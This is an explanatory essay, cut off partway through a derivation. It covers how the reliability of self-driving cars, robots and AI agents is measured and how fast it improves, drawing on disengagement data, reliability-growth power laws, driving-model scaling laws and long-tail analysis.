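# How fast learning-based autonomous systems improve, and how training time grows with task difficulty

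## Measuring how reliable an autonomous system is

A learning-based autonomous system operates without step-by-step human control, and its behaviour comes mostly from data or practice rather than hand-written rules. Examples include self-driving cars, many newer robots and AI software agents. Developers improve these systems through repeated training. How soon a system is good enough for a given job depends on how quickly its failures become rarer and how much more training a harder job takes. Estimating either requires a measure of reliability.

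In a self-driving car, a neural network (a large mathematical function whose internal numbers are set by training) can turn camera images into steering and braking. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla switched its city driving to such a network months before its highway driving, which ran on hand-written commands until the end of September 2024. Robot arms often learn by copying people. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of robot challenges explains that a person steers the arm remotely through a task hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model on the demonstrations. The AI company Anthropic describes such models as mapping camera images and an instruction directly to arm motions. A software agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and read the results, and continues until the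 task ends.

All three improve through development cycles. In each cycle, developers collect data, train the system, release a version and record its failures, which guide the next round of data collection. A cycle can also make the system worse, so a reliability figure applies only to one version. Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, analysed records from volunteer Tesla drivers and found that version 14.3.2, which included a rewrite of low-level software, brought back navigation errors and braking for no reason. Version 14.3.3 began to recover. For AI systems that modify themselves, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends treating each update as a repair with its own version number and then testing the system afresh.

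### What counts as a failure

The best-known measure of failure in automated driving is the disengagement, when a human takes over from the system or the system hands back control. For years, California required companies testing on its roads to report disengagements. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, limited the term to cases where the technology failed or safe operation required the driver to take immediate control.

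A critical disengagement is a takeover that someone judges necessary for safety. The FSD Community Tracker, a volunteer project that logs drives with Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, classes a takeover as critical if it involves avoiding an accident, running a red light or driving on the wrong side of the road. Takeovers involving a wrong lane or a courtesy to another driver are non-critical, and a light tap on the accelerator is not a disengagement.

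It is hard to judge whether a takeover was needed, because the takeover prevents the event that would have shown it. Kalra and Paddock note in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that developers can analyse the incident afterwards to estimate what the car would have done. Even so, a nervous driver will disengage the same software more often than a calm one. California has now abandoned the measure. Its motor vehicle department, the DMV, wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reports had included precautionary and routine takeovers and had not provided meaningful safety insights. Companies must instead report takeovers that follow a malfunction or degradation of the driving system.

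Once we choose which kind of failure to count, the distance between failures, M, is the number of miles driven divided by the number of failures. For other machines, the numerator can be hours or attempts. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) report that a towel-folding robot from DYNA folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success. It failed about once per 170 napkins, or once every five hours. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, one of the field's problems is that operators rarely record how much a system has been used, so its failure rate can't be calculated even when its failures are counted.

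### The constant-failure-rate model

M is an average, and a passenger wants to know the chance that one particular trip goes well. The simplest way from one to the other is to assume that every mile carries the same small chance of failure, 1/M, whatever happened on the miles before. The chance of getting through one mile is then 1 − 1/M. For x miles, multiply that number by itself x times, which for large M comes very close to

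P(no failure in x miles) = exp(−x/M)

where exp(−x/M) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x/M. The US standards institute's handbook page, NIST's *Exponential*, describes this as the simplest of all lifetime models and the only one with a constant failure rate.

Take M = 1,950 miles, Roth's estimate of the distance between critical disengagements for Tesla's version 14 software in June 2026.

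| Distance without a failure | Chance |
|---|---|
| 10 miles | 99.5% |
| 100 miles | 95% |
| 1,000 miles | 60% |
| 1,350 miles | 50% |
| 1,950 miles | 37% |
| 5,000 miles | 8% |

Half of all runs fail by about 1,350 miles, which is M times the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693). Only 37% reach M, because a minority of very long runs pulls the average above the median. The model also assumes that past driving doesn't affect the chance of failure, so a car that has just driven 1,000 miles without failing is as likely to fail on the next mile as one just starting out. Doubling the distance squares the chance of success. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same rule to software tasks, using the time a human would need in place of miles.

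NIST recommends assuming a constant failure rate for the long flat stretch of a product's life, after the early faults and before wear sets in. Where the rate changes, engineers can use a separate constant for each week or month. For software that changes with every release, one M per version is the natural choice. Results from AI agents also give the assumption some support. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared several curve shapes for 36 combinations of model and task, and an equal chance of failure at every step fitted best in 28. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a critical length.

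The main source of error is combining data from different conditions. Suppose half of a fleet drives on hard roads with M = 500 and the other half on easy roads with M = 5,000. At the start, the fleet averages one failure per 909 miles. Of the cars that complete 500 miles without a failure, 71% are on easy roads, and together these remaining cars average one failure per 1,390 miles or so. The failure rate seems to fall during the run, although no car has become safer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this for software agents: a success curve that suggests a falling failure rate can come entirely from tasks that each have a constant rate. To tell whether the rate really falls within a task, researchers need repeated runs of that task and some assumptions that the data cannot check. The formula exp(−x/M) is therefore a sound first approximation for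 one version of a system under one set of conditions, but it is less accurate for an average over many.

Researchers who study software agents often fix a success rate, usually 50%, and report the task length at which an agent reaches it. They call this length the agent's time horizon.

### Nines and doublings

Engineers count large gains in reliability in nines. One nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9% success. If M, the mean distance between failures, is 1,950 miles, a ten-mile trip succeeds 99.5% of the time. Adding a nine raises M to 19,500 miles and the success rate to 99.95%. A passenger would hardly notice the difference, but a company running a million such trips a week would have about 510 failures a week instead of about 5,100.

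Progress over calendar time usually comes as a doubling time, the time in which M doubles. Three doublings multiply M by 8 and four by 16, so a factor of ten lies in between, at log₂(10) = 3.32 doublings. Multiplying the doubling time by 3.32 therefore gives the time per nine:

| Doubling time | Time per nine |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 13 months |
| 12 months | 40 months |
| 20 months | 66 months |

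A system that needs two more nines of reliability takes a little over two years to gain them at the fastest of these rates and eleven years at the slowest.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the process was a "march of nines" in which every nine takes the same amount of work. He thought his team had got through two or perhaps three in about five years. That would imply a doubling time of six to nine months, but he was giving a rough impression from memory, without measurements.

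### Why a flawless demonstration is weak evidence

A poor system that fails every 100 miles still completes a ten-mile demonstration without a fault 90% of the time. A system with M = 1,950 does so 99.5% of the time, and one with M = 100,000 practically always. A clean ride is almost equally likely from all three, so it is very weak evidence of which one is driving. Karpathy told Patel about a perfect ride he took around Palo Alto in about 2014, in an early car from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. He thought the technology was very close, "and then it still took a long time".

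Even 100 rides without a mistake are weak evidence that a car is as reliable as a human driver. The newsletter Understanding Robots describes nearly flawless trips with Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox in San Francisco in 2026, and argues that a rider should no longer expect a mistake even in 100 typical rides. If each ride is ten miles, 100 rides cover 1,000 miles, and by the formula a car with M = 1,950 has a 60% chance of driving that far without a critical disengagement. Human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes. The conditions of the rides also matter, since the Zoox ride had to start at a storefront and end at one of a dozen or so hand-picked places, and the Tesla had a safety driver behind the wheel.

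Record streaks are hard to interpret. The Next Web reports that the longest confirmed Tesla run without intervention was 2,833 miles, coast to coast. At M = 1,950, a single attempt at that distance has a 23% chance of avoiding a critical disengagement, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 93%. But the same article puts the average distance without any intervention at around 25 miles. With M = 25 and a constant rate, a 2,833-mile run would be practically impossible, so the record must have come from unusually favourable driving and is poor evidence about an ordinary commute.

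For a test with no failures, Kalra and Paddock calculate the number of miles required as n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where C is the desired confidence and R is the probability of driving one mile without a failure. At 95% confidence, n is about three times M. Showing that a system's M is at least 1,950 miles therefore takes about 5,800 miles without a failure, all on the same version and on representative roads. New releases seldom have that much test data. Roth traced an apparent peak of 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement, for Tesla's version 14.1, to a handful of drives by early users. As more drives were recorded, the figure fell to between 1,500 and 2,000 miles.

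### Five shapes of growth

Two measurements of M determine a rate of improvement only if the shape of the curve is already known. The table shows five imaginary systems whose M rises from 100 to 400 miles between year 1 and year 2.

| Growth | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | On a logarithmic plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 400 | 700 | 1,000 | Rises ever more slowly |
| Power law | 100 | 400 | 900 | 1,600 | Rises ever more slowly, but is straight if the time axis is logarithmic too |
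| Exponential | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 | Straight line |
| Faster than exponential | 100 | 400 | 3,200 | 51,200 | Bends upwards |
| S-shaped | 100 | 400 | 800 | 960 | Climbs steeply, then levels off at a ceiling |

On a logarithmic plot, equal distances on the vertical axis represent equal multiples, so 100 is as far from 1,000 as 1,000 is from 10,000. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time and appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

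Linear growth adds the same number of miles each year, here 300, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by another fixed factor. In the example, M grows with the square of time, so doubling the elapsed time quadruples it. Its doubling time is about 5 months at year 1 and about 20 months at year 4. With faster-than-exponential growth, the yearly multiple increases each year, from 4 to 8 to 16 in the table.

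S-shaped growth is the most likely to mislead a forecaster, because its early part looks almost the same as exponential growth. The ceiling in the example is 1,000 miles. A real system's ceiling might come from a sensor that cannot see through heavy rain, which more training would not fix.

The measured rate of improvement also depends on the starting point. When Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, praised an exponential improvement in the company's driving software, Fortune pointed out that the older figures included versions from before Tesla switched to a neural network for highway driving. The gain in highway miles per disengagement looked much more linear when counted from the switch.

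### Reliability, deployment and range of conditions

The reliability of autonomous systems, the number in use and the range of conditions they can handle can change independently, sometimes in opposite directions. News reports often conflate the three.

Deployment is the easiest to count. Waymo went from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). A tenfold rise in rides over about two years means they doubled roughly every seven months, but this measures how fast the business grew, and M could have stayed the same throughout.

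A growing fleet can also produce more failures even as each car becomes safer. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026), although the company has reported fewer crashes per million miles every year since 2023. The total could triple while the rate fell if the cars drove more than three times as far as the year before.

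The range of conditions covers road types, speeds, weather and, for a robot, the objects and rooms it can handle. DYNA's commercial folding robots reached 99% acceptable quality on towels and napkins for business customers, but Rivière and Denain point out that a household robot would face far more varied clothing. In November 2026 Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in all its markets but continued its city service. The Bulgarian daily Sega reported in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) that California had barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after they repeatedly drove into active construction zones.

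Operating in a wider range of conditions can lower M even if the software doesn't change. Suppose a car fails once per 2,000 miles on familiar roads and once per 200 miles on a new kind of road. If the new roads make up a tenth of its driving, they cause more than half of its failures, and M across all its driving drops to about 1,050 miles. If the car stopped using the new roads, M would return to 2,000 miles, again with no change in the software.

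## How effort turns into improvement over time

The yearly growth in M, the distance between failures, depends on how much each extra mile or hour of testing improves the system and how fast those miles or hours accumulate. In the 1960s, engineers began measuring how much testing improved aircraft parts. Researchers now measure something similar for the neural networks that drive cars.

### Reliability growth as a power law

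In 1964 an engineer named Duane plotted the failures of aircraft accessories against the total time his company had tested them, with both axes logarithmic. The points lay close to a straight line, according to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of how the US Department of Defense tests equipment. A straight line on such a plot means a power law:

M = kE^a

Here E is the cumulative effort, such as the total hours or miles of testing so far. The constant k depends on the system, and the exponent a determines how fast M grows with E. With a = 0.5, M grows with the square root of E, so doubling M takes four times as much total testing. Crow later turned Duane's observation into a statistical model in which failures arrive at random, at an average rate that falls as a power of E. Engineers call it the Crow-AMSAA model, after Crow and the US Army office that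 popularised it.

Typical exponents in industry run from 0.3 to 0.6, according to NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*. In one of NIST's worked examples, a machine fails eight times in a 1,500-hour test, after 33, 76, 145, 347, 555, 811, 1,212 and 1,499 hours. The average over the whole test is about 187 hours per failure, but that includes the early period, when failures were more frequent. Dividing this average by 1 − a, where the exponent a is 0.437, gives an M of about 333 hours at the end of the test. Estimates from so few failures are rough. In another NIST example, with ten failures in 1,500 hours, the exponent is 0.52 and the final M is 310 hours, with an 80% confidence interval of 158 to 549 hours.

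Returns diminish because testing tends to reveal the most common faults first. A fault that causes a failure every 100 miles shows up almost at once, and fixing it makes a large difference. One that causes a failure every 100,000 miles takes about a thousand times as long to appear, and fixing it prevents far fewer failures. The National Research Council adds that M rises in steps, when engineers change the design, whereas the formula treats it as rising smoothly, even during a test. The formula also assumes that test conditions stay the same, but moving from cold to hot tests can lower M even after engineers have removed faults.

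Reliability may also stop improving. Jones, a NASA engineer, argues in *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* that most equipment goes through a short period of early failures and then settles at a constant failure rate. He uses a set of 56 failures that Crow had used to illustrate reliability growth. The average failure rate was 0.147 per unit of time up to the seventh failure, at time 47.5, and still 0.135 up to the fiftieth, at time 365. Had it followed a power law with a = 0.5, it would have fallen by nearly two-thirds between those points.

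Jones found the same pattern in nine of 14 data sets from the reliability literature. Four others showed no improvement, perhaps because the testers were only measuring the failure rate, not fixing anything. But his method is sensitive to the constant rate it assumes. For the first five failures in Crow's data, the exponent is 0.55 if the failure rate can eventually fall to zero, and 1.0 if it levels off at about 0.2. Early data can therefore fit either slow improvement that continues or fast improvement that is about to end.

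### A test on California's disengagement reports

*Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events* (Merkel, 2018) applied this kind of model to self-driving cars. Merkel used the disengagement reports that Waymo and Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, had filed in California. Waymo had driven more than 1.4 million miles there since 2014, and Cruise about 141,000 since 2015. Merkel added up the miles and disengagements through each month and fitted two curves to the totals.

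The Gompertz model, which is S-shaped, assumes that testers find few failures at first, then more as they gain experience, then few again. The Musa-Okumoto model assumes that every failure found lowers the failure rate by the same percentage. Musa-Okumoto fitted much better for both Waymo and Cruise. Its typical error was about 2.5 for each company, while the Gompertz model's was 5.7 for Waymo and 7.6 for Cruise.

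We can work out from Merkel's formula how M changes. If λ₀ is the failure rate at the start and each failure found multiplies the rate by exp(−θ), then after E miles

M = 1/λ₀ + θE

M increases linearly with cumulative miles. Once the cars have driven far enough that the starting value matters little, this is a power law with exponent *a* close to 1, well above the usual range for industrial equipment.

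Merkel also fitted the model to the first two-thirds of the months and predicted the rest. The model predicted too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise, but the actual figures were broadly consistent with its predictions. The Gompertz fit didn't converge on a plausible answer. The model's result is encouraging, though a running total is easier to predict than a rate because most of the total has already accumulated when the prediction begins. Waymo was also testing in simulation, on private grounds and increasingly in Arizona, none of which counted towards its California miles. If fixes from this other testing improved the California cars, each California mile would seem to have produced more improvement than it did, and the estimated exponent would be too high.

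The National Research Council's panel was more sceptical of such forecasts. It accepted growth models for planning tests and, with checks, for tracking progress. It did not support using them to predict when a system will reach a required reliability unless they had been thoroughly validated, and it expected validation to show that they fail "past the very near future".

### From effort to calendar time

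The formula M = kE^a does not include time, so to predict M in a given year, we also need to know how E grows.

If cumulative effort E doubles every D years, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) in t years. M grows by that factor raised to the power a, which is 2^(at/D), so it doubles every D/a years. M therefore grows exponentially, even though each extra mile brings less improvement than the one before. For example, if cumulative test miles double every year and a = 0.5, M doubles every two years.

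If effort accumulates at a constant rate instead, E is proportional to t and M grows only as t^a. Doubling M requires the total time since the start to grow by a factor of 2^(1/a), which is 4 when a = 0.5. A company that has been testing for four years would wait until year 16 for the next doubling and until year 64 for the one after that.

| Exponent a | Effort needed to double M | Effort needed for one nine | Doubling time of M if effort doubles yearly | Next doubling after year 4 if effort is constant |
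|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 times | 2,150 times | 40 months | Year 40 |
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 316 times | 30 months | Year 23 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 24 months | Year 16 |
| 0.6 | 3.2 times | 46 times | 20 months | Year 13 |
| 1.0 | 2 times | 10 times | 12 months | Year 8 |

The effort figures are multiples of the total effort spent so far. The effort needed to gain one nine differs by a factor of more than 40 between a = 0.3 and a = 0.6, both normal values in industry.

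Many companies will fall between constant and exponential effort. If a fleet starts from nothing and gains the same number of cars every year, its cumulative miles grow with the square of time, so with a = 0.5, M rises linearly. Exponential growth in M can also end abruptly when a fleet stops expanding. If a fleet's yearly miles have doubled every year for a long time and a = 0.5, M has been doubling every two years. If the company then stops adding cars and yearly miles stay flat, the next doubling of M takes 4.3 years and the one after that about 17, even though nothing has gone wrong with the software or the engineers.

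Waymo's paid rides doubled about every seven months between 2024 and 2026. Rides are probably a poor measure of effort, since many repeat familiar streets and much of the testing happens in simulation. If effort did grow at the same rate as rides, and a were 0.5, M would double about every 14 months.

### The march of nines

Karpathy's rule that every nine takes the same amount of work seems to contradict the power law. His rule implies that M grows exponentially with effort, so a team of constant size would keep adding nines at a steady pace. Under a power law with a = 0.5, each nine takes 100 times the cumulative effort of the one before. A system that reaches some level of reliability after a million miles would gain the next nine at 100 million miles and the one after that at 10 billion.

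The contradiction partly depends on what counts as work. In the Musa-Okumoto model, every failure found lowers the failure rate by the same percentage. If that percentage is 2%, a nine takes 114 failures, whether M is going from 100 to 1,000 miles or from 1,000 to 10,000. But the car has to drive about 45,000 miles to produce the first 114 failures and about 445,000 to produce the next 114. If an engineer spends a day on each failure, every nine takes the same amount of engineering work but ten times as much test driving as the one before. Karpathy described the process to Patel as patching "different pockets of behavior", so he may have had the engineer's work in mind. That work stays about the same for each nine only when a is close to 1. At a = 0.5, the number of failures to fix also grows tenfold with each nine.

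*The March of Nines*, an essay on the technology blog The Technium, reports both Karpathy's rule and a harsher one, that each nine takes ten times as much work as the last. The harsher rule is a power law with a = 1, which is more optimistic than anything in NIST's usual range. The essay also estimates that Waymo has spent about $25 billion so far. If that money bought three nines, the fourth would cost about $8 billion under Karpathy's rule, $225 billion under the harsher one and $2.5 trillion if a = 0.5 applied to money. The essay's own guess is at least another $25 billion and another decade. However, an exponent for test miles doesn't carry over directly to a budget, because a simulated mile can cost much less than one on a road.

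A system can gain nines at a steady pace over calendar time under either rule. Karpathy's rule requires only constant effort, while a power law requires effort to grow exponentially. To gain a nine every two years with a = 0.5, a company must multiply its cumulative effort by 100 every two years, or double it every 3.6 months. After six years it would have done a million times as much testing as at the start, which is implausible for cars on roads. With a = 1, effort has to double every 7.2 months.

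Karpathy's two or three nines at Tesla don't show which rule is right. They would have taken 100 to 1,000 times the cumulative effort if a = 1, and 10,000 to a million times if a = 0.5. The higher figures seem unlikely if effort means engineers' time, but less unlikely if it means data from customers' cars.

### Scaling laws for driving models

When behaviour comes from a neural network, developers can also put effort into training data and computing power, or compute. Researchers measure how much this helps by training many versions of a network with different amounts of each. They usually score each version by its loss, which measures how far its predictions are from recordings it was not trained on. Power laws that relate loss or error to data or compute are called scaling laws.

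*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), from Waymo, is the largest such study of driving. It used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each network received five seconds of the positions and speeds of surrounding road users, along with the road layout and traffic lights, and predicted how eight of those road users would move over the next 11 seconds. Waymo's researchers trained 84 networks across seven compute budgets, with the largest network about 130 times the size of the smallest.

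The loss fell roughly as a power of compute, but the points curved, so a power law that levels off at a floor fitted much better than a plain one. The team did not determine whether the floor came from the real unpredictability of traffic or from limited data, repeated use of the same recordings, or details left out of the simplified inputs.

Waymo's researchers found that using more compute efficiently required both a larger network and more data. The best network size grew as compute to the power 0.63, and the best number of training examples as compute to the power 0.44. With ten times the compute, the best network was therefore 4.3 times as large and trained on 2.8 times as many examples. For the same compute, the best driving networks were about 50 times smaller than the best language models. The researchers suggest that driving models need relatively more data because the recordings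 contain few examples of unusual driving. Smaller networks are also more practical because they have to run in the car.

In an NVIDIA study, *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to steer from camera images, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. The network predicted the car's path over the next three seconds, and they measured how far the end of that path was from where the human driver had gone. As the training data increased, the error fell towards a floor, and the part above the floor followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.4.

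The floor limits further improvement far more than the exponent does. From 8,192 hours, the team estimated that cutting the error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of data, 3% would take 29,000 and 5% would take 273,000. With the same exponent and no floor, a 5% cut would take only about 1,100 more hours. According to the fitted curve, the floor made up about 93% of the error at 8,192 hours, so even unlimited data would reduce that error by only about 7%.

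These forecasts were probably too optimistic. The curve fitted to data up to 2,048 hours predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an accuracy that actually took 8,192. For turns, it predicted 2,789 hours. Different manoeuvres also improved at different rates, with an exponent of 0.41 for staying in a lane and 0.35 for changing lanes.

None of these exponents is a value of a. An exponent of 0.4 for path error in metres doesn't mean miles between failures grow as the 0.4 power of data, because most small path errors cause no failure and a few cause a serious one. But a floor in the failure rate would have a similar effect on M. Imagine a car with M = 1,950 miles whose sensors cause an unavoidable failure every 10,000 miles. If a = 0.5 for all its other failures, 100 times the effort would raise M to about 7,100 miles, instead of 19,500.

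### Does lower loss make a better driver?

All of these prediction errors are open-loop measurements, meaning that the network predicts what happens next in a recording without affecting it. Real driving is closed-loop. If the car drifts 20 centimetres to the left, its next decision starts from there, and small errors can build up until the car reaches a position no human driver in the training data was ever in.

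At Waymo, networks with lower loss also drove better in closed-loop tests. Baniodeh and colleagues gave each network a route and had it drive 30-second scenes in a simulator where some of the other road users could react. A network failed a scene if it caused a collision or if its progress differed greatly from the human driver's. As training compute increased, failures fell in roughly the same way as the loss, also approaching a floor. This is good evidence that the networks drove more like people, but weaker evidence that they drove more safely, since driving more slowly than the human could also count as a failure.

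NVIDIA's researchers found the opposite when they tested their networks in a realistic simulator on two highway routes with little traffic. They measured the average distance the car travelled before leaving the drivable area. This distance increased with up to 256 hours of training data and then stayed at about one kilometre, although the open-loop error kept falling up to 8,192 hours. Neither altering the training images to look more like the simulator's nor enlarging the part of the network that plans the path helped.

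Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers failed to find a link because they compared networks with different designs. That can't explain NVIDIA's result, which held for each design as the data grew. A more likely explanation is the difference in inputs and tests. Waymo's networks received lists of positions and speeds, which look much the same in a simulator as on a road, and chose each move after comparing 128 possible futures. NVIDIA's received simulated camera images and predicted a single path, with no memory of the last few seconds. NVIDIA's result also comes from only two routes, so although it shows that better prediction can fail to improve driving, it doesn't show that this is usual.

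Training a network in closed loop should help, because the network then experiences the results of its own mistakes. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared imitation learning, in which a network copies human drivers, with reinforcement learning, in which it practises in a simulator and receives rewards. The closed-loop scores of the imitation networks followed a curved power law and flattened after about 20,000 scenes. The reinforcement learners used at most 10,000 scenes, had far fewer collisions than the imitation networks and covered 99% of the distance to their goals.

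Jeon and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to extract, from a network's internal activity, its predictions of where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. With more data, the networks became better at ignoring distant vehicles. But in near-collisions they often failed to predict the movement of the dangerous vehicle until too late. The networks also drove worse when the researchers removed other vehicles at random, which should have made driving easier. The average score had therefore risen despite a weakness in the situations that determine M. When the researchers corrected the mistaken predictions inside the network, its planned path became safer, so the weakness seems to come at least partly from poor prediction.

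### New designs produce steps

A scaling law describes one design, but a better design can shift the whole curve, raising M without more data. When Naumann and colleagues replaced the image-processing part of their network with one about twice the size, the new network needed only about 3,000 hours of driving to match the old one's performance with 8,192. A company whose data doubles every year would take almost a year and a half to collect the difference. The new network also improved faster as the data grew.

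Changing what a network learns from can have a similar effect. *DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) took general vision and language models and trained them to drive on 70,000, 700,000 and 70 million video frames. Some models learned only to copy the human driver's path, while others also learned to predict camera images, which gives a network far more to learn from in each frame than a handful of path coordinates. The paper tested one design that breaks images into discrete tokens and another that represents them as continuous values. The table gives the average path error in metres.

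| Design and training | 70,000 frames | 700,000 frames | 70 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete, path only | 2.85 | 1.54 | 1.48 |
| Discrete, path and images | 2.75 | 1.60 | 1.06 |
| Continuous, path only | 3.15 | 1.42 | 1.11 |
| Continuous, path and images | 2.53 | 1.34 | 1.06 |

For the discrete design, the last hundredfold increase in data cut the error by only 4% when the model learned from paths alone, and by 34% when it also predicted images. Li and colleagues conclude that training on paths alone soon yields little further improvement. Their continuous design fits that conclusion less well, because its path-only version still improved by 22%. Image prediction reduced collisions for both designs at the largest scale, by 20% and 16%. The researchers did not fit an exponent or test the models in closed loop on this data.

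The best design can also change with the amount of data. Li and colleagues compared three ways of turning a model's internal state into a path. The one that did worst on about 100,000 frames did best on 70 million, so a company that chooses its design based on small experiments may choose the wrong one.

In the formula, a new design raises k. If a = 0.5, a redesign that doubles M has the same effect as quadrupling all the testing done so far. A company that managed such a redesign every two years would double M every two years even if its testing added almost nothing. The Technium's essay argues that nines usually come this way, with engineers having to find a new method for each one because more of the same work doesn't reach it. That would explain how Karpathy's team could gain nines at a fairly steady pace without a millionfold increase in data. It would also make the pace hard to forecast,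 because nobody can predict when engineers will find the next method.

Steps also distort measurements of the exponent. Suppose a company quadruples its testing and introduces a redesign that doubles M. If a = 0.5, the extra testing also doubles M, so M rises fourfold in total, and a power law fitted to the two points gives a = 1. That fit predicts that the next quadrupling of testing will raise M fourfold again, but without another redesign M will only double. A step can also be downward, as with Tesla's rewrite in version 14.3.2.

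Patel suggested that general vision and language models may already supply much of the perception and common sense that self-driving teams spent years building, so newer kinds of automation could advance faster than cars did. Karpathy only partly agreed. He thought these models still made too many mistakes, and that it was unclear how much they provided without extra work.

### How AI-assisted engineering could bend the curve

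AI tools could help engineers sort through failures, write fixes and build simulated tests. This would change the shape of the improvement curve, rather than only shift it, if the help keeps growing.

The company that tests at a constant rate with a = 0.5 has to wait from year 4 to year 16 for its next doubling. If AI doubles the company's rate of useful effort in year 4, that doubling comes in year 10, and the one after it comes in year 34 instead of year 64. Each doubling still takes four times as long as the last.

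The gain is larger if AI makes effort grow faster. When the doubling time of cumulative effort falls from 12 months to 6, M doubles every 12 months instead of every 24. If that doubling time keeps shrinking because each generation of AI tools helps to build a better one, M grows faster than exponentially and its line on a logarithmic plot bends upwards. AI could also raise the exponent a by selecting the most useful recordings for training. With effort doubling every year, raising a from 0.4 to 0.6 would shorten the doubling time of M from 30 months to 20.

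The slowest part of the work limits the overall pace of improvement. If engineers spend half of each development cycle on diagnosis and fixes and the other half on road tests, AI that makes the engineering ten times faster shortens the cycle by 45%. Infinitely fast engineering would only halve it. Simulation can replace some of the road tests, but Merkel points out that Waymo's simulated scenes often started from disengagements on real roads, so simulation may make each road mile more useful without removing the need for road tests. Road tests also take up more of the cycle as a car improves, because a higher M takes more miles to confirm.

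## Why rare failures slow learning and testing

A car that already drives well fails mostly in situations it seldom meets. So its developers collect few examples for teaching the network to handle those situations, and they have to drive much further to find out whether a new version handles them better.

Engineers call these situations the long tail. Each kind is rare, but there are many kinds, and together they cause a large share of failures. Koopman (2018), a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, showed that the benefit of testing depends heavily on the number of kinds. He imagined a billion-mile test of a car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each turns up once per 100 million miles, so by the end of the test the engineers have seen every kind about ten times and, with luck, fixed them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each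 turns up once per 100 billion miles, so the engineers have seen only 1% of them. Fixing those raises M, the distance between failures, from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

In both cases, the car starts with the same M and the test produces about 1,000 surprises, so the failure count alone doesn't show how much the fixes will help. With 100,000 kinds, halving the failure rate would take about 69 billion miles. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might not work when the tail is heavy. His example assumes that a fix for one surprise does nothing for the others. But a network that has learned to avoid a mattress on the road may also avoid a sofa, and much of the disagreement about the long tail is over how often fixes carry over in this way.

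### The cost of encountering rare situations

In a real tail, some situations are much rarer than others. A Zipf distribution is a common way to describe this. It gives the i-th most common situation a probability proportional to i^(−β), so a smaller β means a heavier tail. Situations rarer than the thousandth make up 0.06% of the total probability when β = 2, and about 15% when β = 1.25.

Suppose the i-th most common situation has a probability proportional to i^(−β), with β > 1, and a network masters situations from most to least common, failing in all those it hasn't mastered. After it masters the first i situations, its error, ε, is the combined probability of the rest, which is roughly proportional to i^(1−β). With β = 2, halving the error means mastering twice as many situations. The rarest of them is four times as rare as the rarest one mastered before, so developers need four times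 as much data just to encounter it. With β = 1.25, halving the error means mastering 16 times as many situations, and the rarest is 32 times as rare. In general, the data needed to encounter the rare cases grow as ε^(−β/(β−1)).

If every situation the network hasn't mastered causes a failure, M is proportional to 1/ε and grows as a power of the amount of data, with exponent a = (β − 1)/β. For β = 2, a is 0.5, in the middle of the range that NIST reports for industrial equipment. A long tail could therefore produce the power law of reliability growth even if engineers fixed every fault the first time they saw it.

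### Why learning may cost more than encountering

A system may need to see a situation more than once to learn it. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) argues that ordinary driving interferes with learning from rare events, and that this squares the amount of training needed. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua both work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

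The analysis uses a small artificial problem. In 90% of the training examples, the scene is of a common type in which two actions are equally good, so the recorded action is effectively random. The other 10% are rare situations whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, and each has one correct action. The network is trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly after each example or small batch.

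Take one rare situation with probability p, and the internal number that must change for the network to handle it. In T examples, the situation appears about pT times. It pushes the number in the same direction each time, so the total signal is proportional to pT. The common scenes also push the number, but up or down at random, depending on which of the two good actions the driver happened to choose. These pushes average out to zero, but, as in a random walk, the typical distance from the starting point grows as √T. If the input has d dimensions, only about 1/√d of each push affects this particular number, so the noise is about √(T/d). Dividing the signal by the noise gives

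signal-to-noise ratio ≈ p√(Td)

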